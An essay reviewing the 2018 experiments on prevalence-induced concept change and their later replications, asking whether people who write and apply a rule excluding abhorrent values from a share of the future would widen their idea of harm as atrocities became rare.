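# Prevalence-induced concept change: whether people widen their idea of harm as serious harms become rare

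## The question and the ideas it needs

Prevalence-induced concept change is the tendency to count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear members become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named the tendency in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, which reports experiments with coloured dots, faces and research proposals. They offered it as one reason people who work to reduce a social problem may not notice that they are succeeding.

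Universities have review boards that read proposals for experiments on human volunteers and decide which may go ahead. Levari and colleagues wrote several hundred short proposals for people to review as if they sat on such a board. In one, volunteers list the cities they would most like to visit. In another, researchers give volunteers a plant that makes them itch, tell them it is a natural remedy for itching, and record what happens. In a third, volunteers lick a frozen piece of human faeces, and the researchers then offer them mouthwash and measure how much they use.

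Almost any ethics board would approve the proposal with the list of cities and reject the one with the faeces. The proposal with the plant is harder to judge. It involves a lie and some discomfort, but the volunteers are adults who can leave when they like, and the researchers tell them the truth afterwards.

Suppose a board does its work well for ten years. Researchers learn what it will reject and stop sending in their worst ideas, so each year the board rejects fewer terrible proposals. During those years it also starts to reject the itching plant, which it used to approve. Nobody has voted for a stricter policy, and the members would sincerely say they apply the same standard as ever.

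Four terms describe what has happened. The *category* is the set of things the judge is trying to identify, here unethical proposals. If we line up the proposals from harmless to appalling, the *threshold* is the point above which the board says no. A lower threshold means a wider category, because more of the line lies above it. A *borderline case* sits near the middle, where judges disagree or waver, as they might over the plant. *Prevalence* is the share of the cases a judge sees that come from the target end of the line, here the appalling end. In the story, prevalence fell, and then the threshold did too.

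A widening idea of harm can hide a fall in serious harm. Suppose a review board reads 100 proposals in its first year, of which 30 are appalling, 30 borderline and 40 harmless. It rejects all the appalling ones and 10 of the borderline ones, 40 in total. Ten years later it reads 100 proposals again, of which 5 are appalling, 30 borderline and 65 harmless. With its old threshold, the board would reject 15. If it has lowered the threshold and now rejects 25 of the borderline proposals, it rejects 30. An administrator who looks only at the totals would see rejections fall by a quarter and conclude that things had improved a little, even though appalling proposals had fallen by five sixths. To detect the lower threshold, the administrator would have to give the board the same proposals at both dates and compare its decisions.

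Widening a category is not always a mistake. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sensibly starts to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run short. A police officer who stretched "assault" to cover jaywalking in a quiet year would be making a mistake. "Ripe" helps someone choose among the fruit on the shelf, so its meaning should depend on what is there, whereas "felony" and "tumour" should pick out the same things however common they are. It is less obvious whether the meaning of "unethical" should depend on the cases available. A board with no serious harms left to stop may have good reason to turn its attention to lies about plants, and some people would call that progress. But the members should know that they have raised their standards, and those in the story are unaware of it.

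### Changes in meaning, in judgment and in rules

Concept creep is a slower process that superficially resembles prevalence-induced concept change. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term in 2016 for the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts such as abuse, trauma and prejudice. Concepts can broaden in two directions, which *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates with the history of "bullying". In the 1970s the word referred to deliberate, repeated aggression among children against someone weaker. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, as when "bullying" came to include a single act that nobody intended as cruel. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of case, as when people began to apply the word to adults in workplaces.

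McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, describe vertical creep as a lowering of the threshold for identifying harm, which is what the review board did. Horizontal creep, such as extending the idea of bullying from the playground to the office, doesn't depend on lowering that threshold, because a campaign against a colleague can be much crueller than anything children do to each other. If falling prevalence widens concepts at all, we would expect it to cause mainly vertical creep.

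Haslam's main explanation was a growing cultural sensitivity to harm. He also suggested that real declines in violence might have contributed by freeing old words to cover lesser threats. When the 2018 experiments came out, he said in Scientific American's *The Despondent Mind* that this was the first time anyone had proposed a cognitive mechanism that could account for such changes. The mechanism may not account for them, because a change in what a word means differs in several ways from a change in what one person decides.

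A word's meaning belongs to a community of speakers, and it usually takes decades to change. Many of the people who used "bullying" in its narrow sense have since retired or died. The word could widen without anyone changing their mind, if younger speakers learn a broader meaning than their teachers did. Disagreement at one moment doesn't show that anyone has changed, either. McGrath and Haslam describe Danny, a fifteen-year-old who struggles to make friends at his new school after his family moves to another state. People differ over whether to call this trauma, and two of them could disagree for forty years without either changing their mind.

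One person's judgments can shift within an hour even if their definition of a word stays the same. A board member might define "unethical" the same way at nine o'clock and at ten, yet approve the itching-plant proposal the first time and reject it the second. The 2018 experiments concern small, quick shifts of this sort, which the person making them may well not notice.

A written rule is different again, because its wording changes only when somebody with authority rewrites it. One example is the set of diagnostic criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American psychiatric handbook. Haslam and colleagues rightly distinguish changes in those criteria from changes in the everyday meaning of words like "trauma". Everyday usage can broaden while the criteria stay the same, and a committee can loosen a criterion that most of the public has never heard of.

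The three kinds of change can still affect one another, because people have to apply rules, and most rules about harm contain vague words. Officials could apply an unchanged law against "serious cruelty" to more people each decade if they kept lowering their threshold for "serious". Or they could keep the same threshold until a new generation that grew up with a broader meaning of "cruelty" rewrites the law to match. But to draw conclusions about a law from an hour-long button-pressing task in a laboratory, we would need separate evidence that many judges would shift the same way, that the shift would outlast the session, and that it would survive whatever arguments, appeals and precedents surround the rule.

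### Moral trade and exclusion

The most important rule here, which does not yet exist, would determine which values may have a share of the future. It is easiest to understand in light of an idea called moral trade.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul does not think that animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Victoria cares about poverty, but much less than she cares about animals. They agree that Paul will give up meat for as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither has persuaded the other of anything, but each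 judges the agreement better, by their own values, than no agreement. Paul thinks the donation is well worth the small sacrifice of giving up meat, and Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at modest cost.

Ord generalizes this to any two parties by assigning each of their options a pair of numbers, (c₁, c₂), for how choiceworthy it is on the first party's moral view and on the second's. The pair (d₁, d₂) represents what happens if they make no deal. An option is a gain for both when c₁ is greater than d₁ and c₂ is greater than d₂. The parties may still haggle over which of those options to take, but neither will freely accept one that falls below its own no-deal number. Each party therefore needs something to offer. For example, Victoria would have no reason to pay Paul if he had no say over his own diet.

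The gains could be far larger if people were trading galaxies. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term future, describes a society in which most people hold fairly common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia while the minority settled every other galaxy within reach, and both would get very nearly the best future they can conceive of. The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar arrangement, with everyday values near Earth and stranger ones far away. Its author thinks markets, negotiations, wars or even a single autocrat with mixed tastes might each lead to this outcome, but puts its likelihood at only about 5 per cent. The region nearest Earth would be roughly the present world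 without what the author considers its atrocities, including factory farming and extreme poverty.

Pursuing some values would be terrible even at that distance. Suppose someone wants a galaxy in order to fill it with creatures in torment. The creatures have no say in the negotiation, and a trader who cares nothing for them might readily agree. Ord admits that a moral trade which is better according to the views of those who make it can be worse according to everyone else's. An *exclusion criterion* is a rule that denies some values, or the people who hold them, a share of resources or influence because others judge those values too abhorrent. Ordinary law has a loosely similar rule, since no court will enforce a contract for a killing.

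There are decent reasons to want such a rule. On many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and Forethought points out that even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could then destroy most of the value of the future. The same is true of torment that someone wants for its own sake. If a galaxy of torment counts a hundred times as heavily as a galaxy of happiness, then handing over one galaxy in a hundred cancels the value of the other ninety-nine. The rest could offer the tormentors something in exchange for stopping, but that would reward people for having horrible wishes, or for pretending to have them. Ord describes a small-scale version of this problem, in which a man starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. He doubts that it would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that backfired.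 A party that expected blackmail on a cosmic scale might still prefer to deny blackmailers the means to make threats.

Exclusion does harm too. A party without a share has nothing to trade, so everyone loses whatever it might have offered, and it has little reason to keep the peace. Majorities are also prone to ban things out of indifference, without any malice. One obstacle to a good future, according to Forethought, is that a majority may forbid activities that it does not especially value but that a minority values highly.

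So a great deal depends on where the threshold is set. If it is very high, the rule shuts out only those who want suffering for its own sake. If it is somewhat lower, the rule also shuts out those who accept suffering as a by-product of something else they want, such as cheap meat. A still lower threshold might cover harsh punishments, strict upbringings or cruel jokes. Ord begins his paper by observing that some people regard eating meat as the moral equivalent of murder while others see nothing wrong with it. A criterion drawn up by the first group could exclude most people now alive. It might be impossible to change the criterion later, because binding contracts, or territory that is easier to defend than to seize, could make the first division of the cosmos last.

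Suppose advanced AI suppressed the worst atrocities, so that the people who set and apply an exclusion criterion almost never encountered such acts. Would they keep excluding only the values they would have excluded before, or would they lower the threshold to cover milder and milder conduct?

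## The seven experiments of 2018

Levari and colleagues ran seven experiments with Harvard students. The first five were about the colour blue, the sixth used computer-generated faces, and the seventh used research proposals. In all seven, students judged a long series of cases, one at a time. Partway through, the experimenters changed how common the clear members of the category were for some students and left the mix alone for others. They then compared how each group judged the borderline cases at the beginning and at the end.

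| Study | Students | Judgments each | The judgment | What changed for some students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 | Is this dot blue? | Blue dots became rarer in steps |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 | Is this dot blue? | The same, with a warning beforehand |
| 3 | 91 | 800 | Is this dot blue? | The same, with a request to be consistent, or a request and a prize |
| 4 | 37 | 800 | Is this dot blue? | Blue dots became rare in steps or all at once |
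| 5 | 22 | 1,000 | Is this dot blue? | Blue dots became more common |
| 6 | 48 | 800 | Is this person a threat? | Threatening faces became rarer |
| 7 | 84 | 240 | Should researchers run this study? | Unethical proposals became rarer |

### Blue dots

In Study 1, students saw a dot on a grey screen for half a second, then a question mark, and pressed a key marked "blue" or one marked "not blue". The dots came in a hundred shades, from a distinct purple to a distinct blue. A computer chose whether each dot came from the purple half or the blue half of this range. The two halves were equally likely throughout for the stable group, but only for the first 200 dots for the decreasing group. In the decreasing group, the chance of a dot from the blue half then fell to 40, 28 and 16 per cent, for 50 dots at each level, and stayed at 6 per cent for the remaining 650. Over those last 650 dots, a student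 in the stable group would see about 325 from the blue half and a student in the decreasing group about 39.

Levari and colleagues plotted the percentage of dots that students called blue against the dots' shade, with purple on the left and blue on the right. They drew one curve for each group's first 200 dots and another for its last 200. Each curve is roughly S-shaped. It starts near zero, because hardly anyone calls a purple dot blue, climbs through the in-between shades, and levels off near 100 per cent. The shade at which it crosses 50 per cent is a fair measure of the threshold for calling a dot blue.

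In the stable group, the two curves are almost identical. Judging a thousand dots did not by itself change what these students called blue, so tiredness and practice can't explain the change in the other group. In that group, the late curve is higher than the early one in the middle. After seeing few blue dots for a while, students called some shades blue that they had called "not blue" at the start.

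The team tested this pattern with a regression that predicts each answer from the dot's shade, how late in the session it appeared, and the student's group. They looked for a three-way interaction, which Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, treat as the statistical definition of the effect. If shade and time interact, the relation between shade and answer changes during the session, and a three-way interaction means that this change differs between the two groups. The team found this three-way interaction in Study 1, with a coefficient of 12.50 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.85 to 16.09.

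That number is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a student answers "blue". It does not mean that students called 12.5 per cent more dots blue. An increase of one unit in log-odds would raise a shade that students call blue half the time to 73 per cent, but it would raise a shade at 95 per cent only to 98. The coefficient also depends on the units for shade and time, so comparing it with the coefficient of 5.10 for research proposals in Study 7 does not show that people's idea of blue is more than twice as elastic as their idea of what is unethical.

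The three-way coefficient measures a change in how steeply the curve climbs, which isn't quite the same as a change in the threshold. If a curve slid sideways and kept its shape, its log-odds would move by the same amount at every shade, and the regression would capture this with the terms for time and group alone. The coefficient therefore shows that the two groups changed in different ways, but we have to look at the curves to see that the category got wider.

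### Warnings, money and sudden drops

Study 2 tested whether the students in Study 1 had responded as they did because they hadn't noticed that blue dots were disappearing. In Study 1, the experimenters had told them only that some parts of the session might have many blue dots and others few, so a student who assumed that about half the dots were blue might have kept pressing "blue" to match. In Study 2, the experimenters told the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common as the study went on, and told the stable group that nothing would change. The decreasing group's curves still separated.

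Study 3 tested whether people could hold their standard if they tried. It had a stable group and three groups for whom blue dots became rare. The first of these three got no special instructions. The experimenters asked the second to try to give the same answer whenever they saw a dot again. They asked the third to do the same and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent people in the study.

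In the article itself, Levari and colleagues report only that the effect appeared in all three groups, but their supplement compares the groups with one another. The coefficient was 21.98 for students without special instructions, 27.84 for those the experimenters asked to be consistent, and 15.34 for those who also had a chance at the prize money. All three figures come from one regression, so it is fair to compare them. The shift was largest among students who got only the request. Among those who got both the request and the chance at the prize, it was a little over half that size, and about 70 per cent of the size of the shift among students who got neither.

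I would not build much on the finding that asking people to be consistent makes them less so.

The 91 students were spread over four groups, so one group may by chance have had more changeable people than another. The regression also allows for differences between students in where they start and how they drift, but not in how much the steepness of their curves changes. Such regressions tend to make differences between groups look more certain than they are. The same caution applies to the effect of the prize, though that effect is in the expected direction.

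In *Your brain is always looking for problems, according to new research* (2018), an article for general readers, Levari argues that the behaviour can't be entirely under conscious control, because otherwise people would have stayed consistent to win the money. But it may be partly under conscious control, since the shift seems to have shrunk even though the prize was only $10 and most people could expect not to win it. The experiments didn't test a larger or more certain reward, so they don't show how much of the shift a well-motivated judge could eliminate.

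Study 4 tested whether a sudden fall in the share of blue dots had a different effect from a gradual one, since people might overlook a slow change but be on their guard after an abrupt one. The share fell in the usual steps for one group and dropped from 50 to 6 per cent between one dot and the next for another. The coefficients were 15.92 and 15.26, too close to tell apart. With 37 students in three groups, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also compared only the first 200 dots with the last 200, and by then the students who had the sudden drop had already judged 400 dots at the low level. They may have adjusted faster or slower than the others and still reached the same result.

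In Study 5, Levari and colleagues reversed the change, raising the share of dots from the blue half in steps from 6 per cent of the first 200 to 50 per cent. This time the late curve ran below the early one in the middle, and the coefficient was negative (−8.13). As blue dots became common, students stopped calling some of the in-between shades blue. So people do not simply apply a label more generously the longer they use it. The result also suggests that a threshold which had fallen while serious cases were rare might rise if they returned. But no student in any of the seven studies saw prevalence fall and then recover, so the studies do not show whether people would return to their old threshold.

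### Threatening faces

After studying judgments of color, the team wanted to test a judgment that people make about one another. For Study 6 they took faces from earlier research by Alexander Todorov and colleagues, who had used a computer model to generate faces at random and had asked people how threatening each one looked. Levari and colleagues used morphing software to blend the highest-rated faces with the lowest-rated ones, producing a graded series of 60 faces from not very threatening to very threatening.

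Each face appeared for half a second, like the dots, and the student pressed "threat" or "no threat". Students were asked to judge the person rather than the expression. In the stable group, half the faces came from the threatening half of the series throughout. In the decreasing group, that share fell in the same steps as before, from 50 per cent to 6 per cent, and stayed there for the last 450 faces. Over those 450 faces, a student in the decreasing group saw about 27 from the threatening half, compared with about 225 for a student in the stable group.

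The curves showed the same pattern as those for the dots. In the stable group, the early and late curves coincided. In the decreasing group, students were more likely at the end of the session than at the beginning to call a face in the middle of the series a threat. The coefficient was 4.84, with an interval from 3.12 to 6.53.

The consequences of such a shift are easier to see with faces than with dots. A student now judges a middling face to be threatening when they would have judged it non-threatening at the start, though only the mix of faces shown with it has changed. Levari compares this to a new neighbourhood watch volunteer who calls the police about assaults and burglaries and, once those have become rare, about jaywalking and loitering. His illustration goes further than the experiment. The student forms a snap impression from a half-second look at an artificial face, knowing nothing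 of what the person has done or wants to do, while a volunteer who watches a man loiter for an hour knows at least a little.

The scale for the faces is also more subjective than the one for the dots, because how threatening a face is can be measured only by asking people, whereas the blue light a screen gives off can be measured directly. Levari and colleagues acknowledge this, and call a face's average rating its "objective threateningness" only to keep their wording consistent. The label doesn't mean that the students were right at first and wrong later.

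### Research proposals

After the dots and the faces, the team wondered whether they had merely found a quirk of the visual system. Levari recalls that they expected moral judgments to be steadier. Someone who thinks violence is wrong today should think so tomorrow, however much violence they happen to see in between. (The supplement to the paper gives the opposite prediction, that students would become stricter. Little depends on which of the two the team believed beforehand.)

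Ethics has no physical measure, so the researchers created a scale from people's ratings. They wrote 381 proposals for experiments, each about 25 words long, and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater received a dollar for reading 76 proposals and answering the question "Should this experiment be allowed to be conducted?" on a scale from 1, "definitely not", to 7, "definitely". Everyone rated the same 15 proposals, plus others that only some raters saw. The team took the ratings of the shared proposals as evidence that the raters agreed closely. They dropped the ratings of five people who failed questions that checked whether they were reading.

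Proposals with an average rating above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and those at 4 or below as unethical. The list of cities was classed as ethical, the itching plant as ambiguous and the frozen faeces as unethical. The team then kept the proposals in each class on which raters disagreed least, which left 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical.

The middle of the scale is 4, so raters, on average, leaned towards allowing the proposals that this procedure classes as "ambiguous". They also did not differ very much in their ratings of them. A proposal that half the public found monstrous and the other half found fine would have had a middling average too, but it would have been a poor candidate for the final set. Study 7 is therefore about lukewarm cases more than divisive ones such as eating meat, which Ord uses to show how far people's moral views can differ.

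The 84 students played members of a review board. They read each proposal for as long as they liked and pressed "approve" or "reject". For the stable group, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the decreasing group, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals, then 25, 16.6 and 8.3 per cent for the next three sets of 24, and about 4 per cent, or roughly three proposals, for the last 72.

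The percentages for the decreasing group add up to about 47 unethical proposals out of 240. That leaves 193 others, which is exactly the number of ethical (113) and ambiguous (80) proposals in stock. In the stable group, a third of the 240 proposals were unethical, which is 80, again exactly the number in stock. This suggests that no student read the same proposal twice and that only ethical proposals replaced the missing unethical ones. If so, students in both groups read the same 80 ambiguous proposals over the session, but the decreasing group read more ethical proposals and fewer unethical ones.

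The shift in Study 7 may be slightly different in kind from the shift in the dot studies. A student in the dot studies judged a thousand dots in a hundred shades, so they saw the same shade repeatedly and could contradict an earlier answer to it. A student on the imaginary review board saw the itching plant proposal only once, so they could not reverse their verdict on it. But they could treat later proposals differently from earlier ones that outside raters had found about as acceptable.

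Levari and colleagues found that students in the decreasing group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals among the last 48 than among the first 48, while the two curves for the stable group coincided. The coefficient was 5.10, with an interval from 3.09 to 7.10. The team shows the size of the change as a gap between two curves and gives no percentage, but readers can calculate one from the students' answers, which the team published as *Data and Materials for "Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment"* (2018).

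The paper's abstract describes participants as coming to see "innocuous requests as unethical", but the body calls these proposals ambiguous, which is more accurate because the one about the itching plant, for example, is not innocuous. Someone who reads only the abstract might think that students rejected harmless proposals such as the list of cities.

### Inconsistency and error

Levari and colleagues conclude that in all seven studies the concept change "occurred when it should not have". They liken their tasks to identifying felonies, where the standard should stay fixed, rather than to picking ripe fruit, where it can reasonably shift.

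In the Harvard Gazette's *We solved the problem! Now let's unsolve it* (2018), Gilbert used medical examples to show when a definition should change and when it should not. If an emergency room is full of gunshot victims, a man with a broken arm has to wait, but on a quiet Sunday the doctor should see him at once. Gilbert thought it would be absurd to make him wait just to keep the definition of "needing immediate attention" constant. A radiologist looking for tumours, however, should not change what counts as a tumour. Gilbert added that the studies do not address whether society's wider definitions of its problems are good or bad.

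According to the paper's supplement, the standard analysis for detection tasks could not be used because it needs right answers, and there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue, a face threatening or a proposal acceptable. If so, a student who calls more shades blue at the end has been inconsistent without being wrong about the dots, and inconsistency is a fault only if consistency was part of the job. The experimenters asked for consistency in only two groups, both in Study 3. A student in Study 7 who thought a review board's task is to weed out the worst of whatever arrives would be behaving like the emergency doctor, and nothing in the instructions ruled out that reading.

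So the experiments are good evidence that people's standards shift, but weaker evidence that people make mistakes as a result. The shift alone would be a problem for an exclusion criterion, because two parties with identical values could receive different verdicts if one was judged while atrocities were common and the other after they had become rare. This would be unfair even if neither verdict was mistaken.

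### From a laboratory session to a lasting rule

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that its strength was finding the same effect in such different tasks, and that the challenge would be to see how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. The basic result is easier to trust because the team did not look at the data from a study until they had finished recruiting for it, and because they reported every exclusion, eight people out of 350. Excluding them did not change which results were statistically significant.

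All 342 participants who remained were students at one university, and most were about twenty years old. In Study 7, only 16 of the 84 were men. Later teams have tried the tasks on other people, including Devine and colleagues, who tested adults over sixty. Each student took part in only one session, so a shift that lasted through the session could still have faded within hours. To change who gets a share of the future, a shift would have to last for years or be written into something that does.

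Participants could answer only yes or no, so a student who had come to find the itching plant somewhat worse would press the same key as one who found it as bad as before but had become stricter. Real decisions about harm usually allow something in between, such as a warning, a fine or a request for changes. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, also describe the original tasks as sorting things that vary along a single continuous dimension. Abhorrent values are harder to place on one scale. Wanting a creature to suffer is different in kind from not caring whether it does, and a judge who became stricter about one might not become stricter about the other.

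Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the shift reversed when people got feedback after every dot. The students' decisions also had no consequences, since rejecting a proposal did not stop any real research. They decided alone, whereas members of a real board talk to one another, remember what they decided last month and hear from people they have turned down.

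The participants also had no written rule to apply; the experimenters gave them a word or a question and left them to interpret it. Levari suggests that a neighbourhood watch volunteer should write down at the start which offences to worry about. Gilbert similarly told Scientific American that people should say what would count as solving a problem before they try to solve it. Both ideas are plausible, but none of the seven experiments tested them. An exclusion criterion would presumably be written down, so these experiments apply to it only where its wording leaves room for judgment.

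The clear cases never disappeared in these experiments. Blue dots and threatening faces levelled off at 6 per cent and unethical proposals at about 4, so a student near the end of Study 7 still saw a proposal as extreme as the frozen faeces about once in every two dozen. If advanced AI suppressed atrocities almost completely, the people applying an exclusion criterion might go for decades without seeing one, and the experiments don't show whether that would push the threshold further down. The experiments also tested only one step, whereas the fear about the future is of a repeating process, in which people exclude the worst conduct, lower the threshold, exclude what is now the worst, and lower it again. Levari and colleagues made the unethical proposals rare and found that students began rejecting some of the ambiguous ones. They did not then remove the ambiguous ones to see whether students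 would start rejecting harmless proposals such as the list of cities.

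## Replications and extensions to social and moral judgments

Only Study 7 of the seven 2018 experiments asked people to judge right and wrong. An argument about which values to exclude therefore rests mainly on 84 Harvard students who judged research proposals for an imaginary review board. Later studies vary in how closely they match that task. One team used the same proposals, and another asked people what counts as mental illness. The rest used pictures of bodies, masculine and feminine faces, or invented characters.

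### The review board with older members

Devine and colleagues gave the proposal task to 60 people aged 18 to 35 (average age 22) and 60 people aged 60 or over (average age 70). Everyone judged 240 proposals from the 2018 set and 800 coloured dots. Within each age group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either a stable mix or one in which the unethical proposals and blue dots became rare.

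The team saw reasons why older people's thresholds might shift either less or more than younger people's. Older people tend to repeat their earlier answers even when circumstances change, which would keep their thresholds where they were. But they may also rely less on a remembered standard and more on what is in front of them, which would make their thresholds drift further.

Like the Harvard students, the younger adults rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as unethical ones became rare. The coefficient for the three-way interaction was 1.19, with a standard error of 0.22. For the older adults it was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The team also tested the difference between the groups directly and found one (0.90, with a standard error of 0.25), which a significant result in only one group would not have established. The results are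 still consistent with a small shift among the older adults, up to about two fifths as large as the younger adults' shift. Both coefficients are well below the 5.10 in the original Study 7, but the two papers may use different scales, so the effect was not necessarily smaller.

For a dot a third of the way from purple to blue, the share of younger adults who called it blue rose from 19 per cent at the start to 73 per cent at the end. Among older adults it rose from 30 to 58 per cent. The paper gives a similar example for a research proposal, but the wording is muddled. It reports that 33 per cent of younger adults and 44 per cent of older adults would *not* allow the study at the start, and that 50 per cent of younger adults and 42 per cent of older adults *would* allow it at the end. "Would allow" may be a slip for "would not allow". Half of the younger adults rejected the study at the end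 on either reading. Among older adults, rejections rose from 44 to 58 per cent if the text is correct, or fell slightly to 42 per cent if it is a slip, and only the second reading fits the regression well.

On this proposal, the younger adults shifted by 17 percentage points, compared with 54 for the dot. Devine and colleagues admit that the examples are anecdotal, and one proposal is weak evidence, but a shift in percentage points is easier to picture than a coefficient.

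To explain the age gap, the team used a model in which each answer depends on the current case, the cases a participant has recently seen, and the answers they have recently given. The older adults' answers to the dots depended slightly more on their own recent answers, and the influence of those answers faded more slowly. Someone who tends to repeat answers and has just pressed "not blue" twenty times is likely to press it again, which works against a widening category. For the proposals, the model's estimates did not differ notably between the age groups, so the model offers a reason why older people's colour judgments shifted less, but not why their ethical judgments did.

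The older adults also took longer, by about a fifth of a second per dot and nearly two and a half seconds per proposal. Devine and colleagues note that the effect was also smallest for the proposals in the 2018 experiments, where about five seconds passed between proposals and less than one second between dots. The scales differ, so the comparison is loose. In further work, *Less Prevalence-induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) attribute the age gap to response times and describe the shift as sensitive to time and motivation. If the shift weakens when people have longer between cases, it may be faint in a court or committee that decides one case a month, but nobody has tested gaps of that length. People of 70 also differ from people of 22 in much besides speed, including when they learned what counts as an acceptable experiment.

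The team had a good reason to study older people. Outside the laboratory, the prevalence of a social problem changes over decades, and older people have lived through more of that change. If the people who eventually write an exclusion criterion are closer in age to the older participants than to undergraduates, estimates from students may overstate how readily their judgments would shift within a session. An hour of judging proposals can't show whether a lifetime of gradual change would shift them.

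This study has two limits as a check on the original moral finding. David Levari, the first author of the 2018 paper, is also an author of this one, so the replication does not come from an independent team. Most of the participants were again women, and at most 38 of the 204 people who judged the proposals across the two studies were men. The work has also appeared in several versions, including preprints and an article that Devine lists as *Human Ageing is Associated with More Rigid Concept Spaces* (2022), so a reader could easily mistake one replication for several.

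### Mental illness

In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), a Leipzig team with no member from the 2018 group, adapted Study 7 to judgments of mental illness. They first asked 1,031 people in Germany how far short statements described a mental illness. The statements included descriptions of a person who cannot tell whether things are real or only happening in their mind, someone who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw, and someone who smacks their lips while eating. The team kept the 240 statements on which raters agreed most.

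They then showed the statements one at a time to 138 students, none of whom studied medicine or psychology, and asked whether each was part of a mental illness. For 71 students, a third of the statements described clear illness throughout. For the other 67, that share fell in the same steps as in Study 7. Compared with the stable group, these students became more willing to say "illness" as the session went on. The interaction between group and time was 0.51 (p = 0.02), which multiplies the odds of answering "illness" by 1.66. If students called a statement an illness half the time, that change would raise the rate to about 62 per cent.

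This is weak evidence, as Speerforck and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that their study had a 65 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. That estimate adds less than it appears to, because they calculated it from the effect they had found, and any result with a p-value of 0.02 gives a figure near 65 per cent. It does mean that if the true effect is as large as the one they found, a repeat with the same number of students would miss it about one time in three. The repeat would miss it more often if the true effect is smaller, which is common when a study has only just reached significance.

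The statistical result also differs from that of 2018, which rested on the three-way interaction that defines the effect. Speerforck and colleagues compared several models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with better fit to the data and worsens with extra terms. The best model did not include the three-way interaction, so by the strict definition they did not find prevalence-induced concept change.

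That verdict seems too harsh, because a threshold can fall without any three-way interaction. If the curve shifts sideways, the change appears in the interaction between group and time, which is what the Leipzig study found. That result may therefore be a more direct sign of a wider category than the 2018 coefficients are. But the two studies found different patterns, so the Leipzig result does not repeat the 2018 finding.

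Judging someone mentally ill also differs from judging that someone has done wrong. People who call a withdrawn person ill may want that person to get help, whereas people who call a research proposal unethical want to stop it. Speerforck and colleagues discuss how a wider concept of illness might increase empathy and tolerance, but might also make people with severe illness seem more alien. An exclusion criterion would take something away from everyone who met it. It is unknown whether judges widen a category as readily when the people placed in it lose a great deal.

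### Women's and men's bodies

The best-documented attempt to repeat a result of this kind concerns body size. In 2022, Devine and three colleagues published an experiment in which 419 young women each judged 800 computer-generated pictures of women's bodies as "overweight" or "not overweight". Each picture appeared for half a second. About half of the women saw an even mix of thin and heavier bodies throughout. For the others, the share of thin bodies rose from 50 to 94 per cent. By the end, this second group called more of the medium-sized bodies overweight (coefficient 3.85, 95 per cent interval 3.10 to 4.61). The team had also expected changes in how the women judged their own bodies, but did not find them.

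Two years later, Transparent Replications, a Clearer Thinking project that repeats randomly chosen studies from prestigious psychology journals, reran the main task with 201 young women. This time the coefficient was 0.53, with an interval from −0.38 to 1.43. Because the interval included zero, the finding failed to replicate by the usual standard.

The team then noticed a flaw in the original design, which its replication had copied. The pictures were all based on one figure with a body mass index of 19.79. The experimenters counted the 30 pictures with a lower index as "thin" and the 30 with a higher index as "overweight". The World Health Organization's range for normal weight is 18.5 to 24.9, so the lightest "overweight" picture, at 21.55, showed a woman of normal weight, and participants in the original study called her "not overweight" 96 per cent of the time. The bodies that people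 really disagreed about, with an index between about 23 and 32, were all in the "overweight" set, so they became rare along with the heavy ones.

The effect should appear in borderline cases, and these women saw hardly any. In the last 200 judgments, a woman in the changing group saw about 12 pictures from the "overweight" set, which contained 30 bodies. She had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing the body at 23.35 at all. The original team assumed that the basic figure would be the most ambiguous one, and calculated on that basis that 140 women would be enough. It recruited about three times as many only because its other hypotheses required them. Clearer Thinking tested only the main hypothesis and chose a sample of 200.

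Clearer Thinking also published the raw percentages for the ambiguous bodies, which give a different impression from the coefficients. The table shows how often women called each body overweight in their last 200 judgments.

| Body mass index | 2022, heavier bodies rare | 2022, stable mix | 2024, heavier bodies rare | 2024, stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.35 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.37 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
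| 27.37 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
| 29.57 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.84 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

In every row of both studies, the women who had been seeing few heavier bodies said "overweight" more often. The average gap across the five bodies is 7.4 percentage points in the original and 7.6 in the replication. The replication's average is imprecise because the changing group made only 204 judgments of these bodies. The ten rows are also not independent, since the same women contributed to several of them. But on the bodies where a shift in threshold would show, the failed replication's results are similar to the original's.

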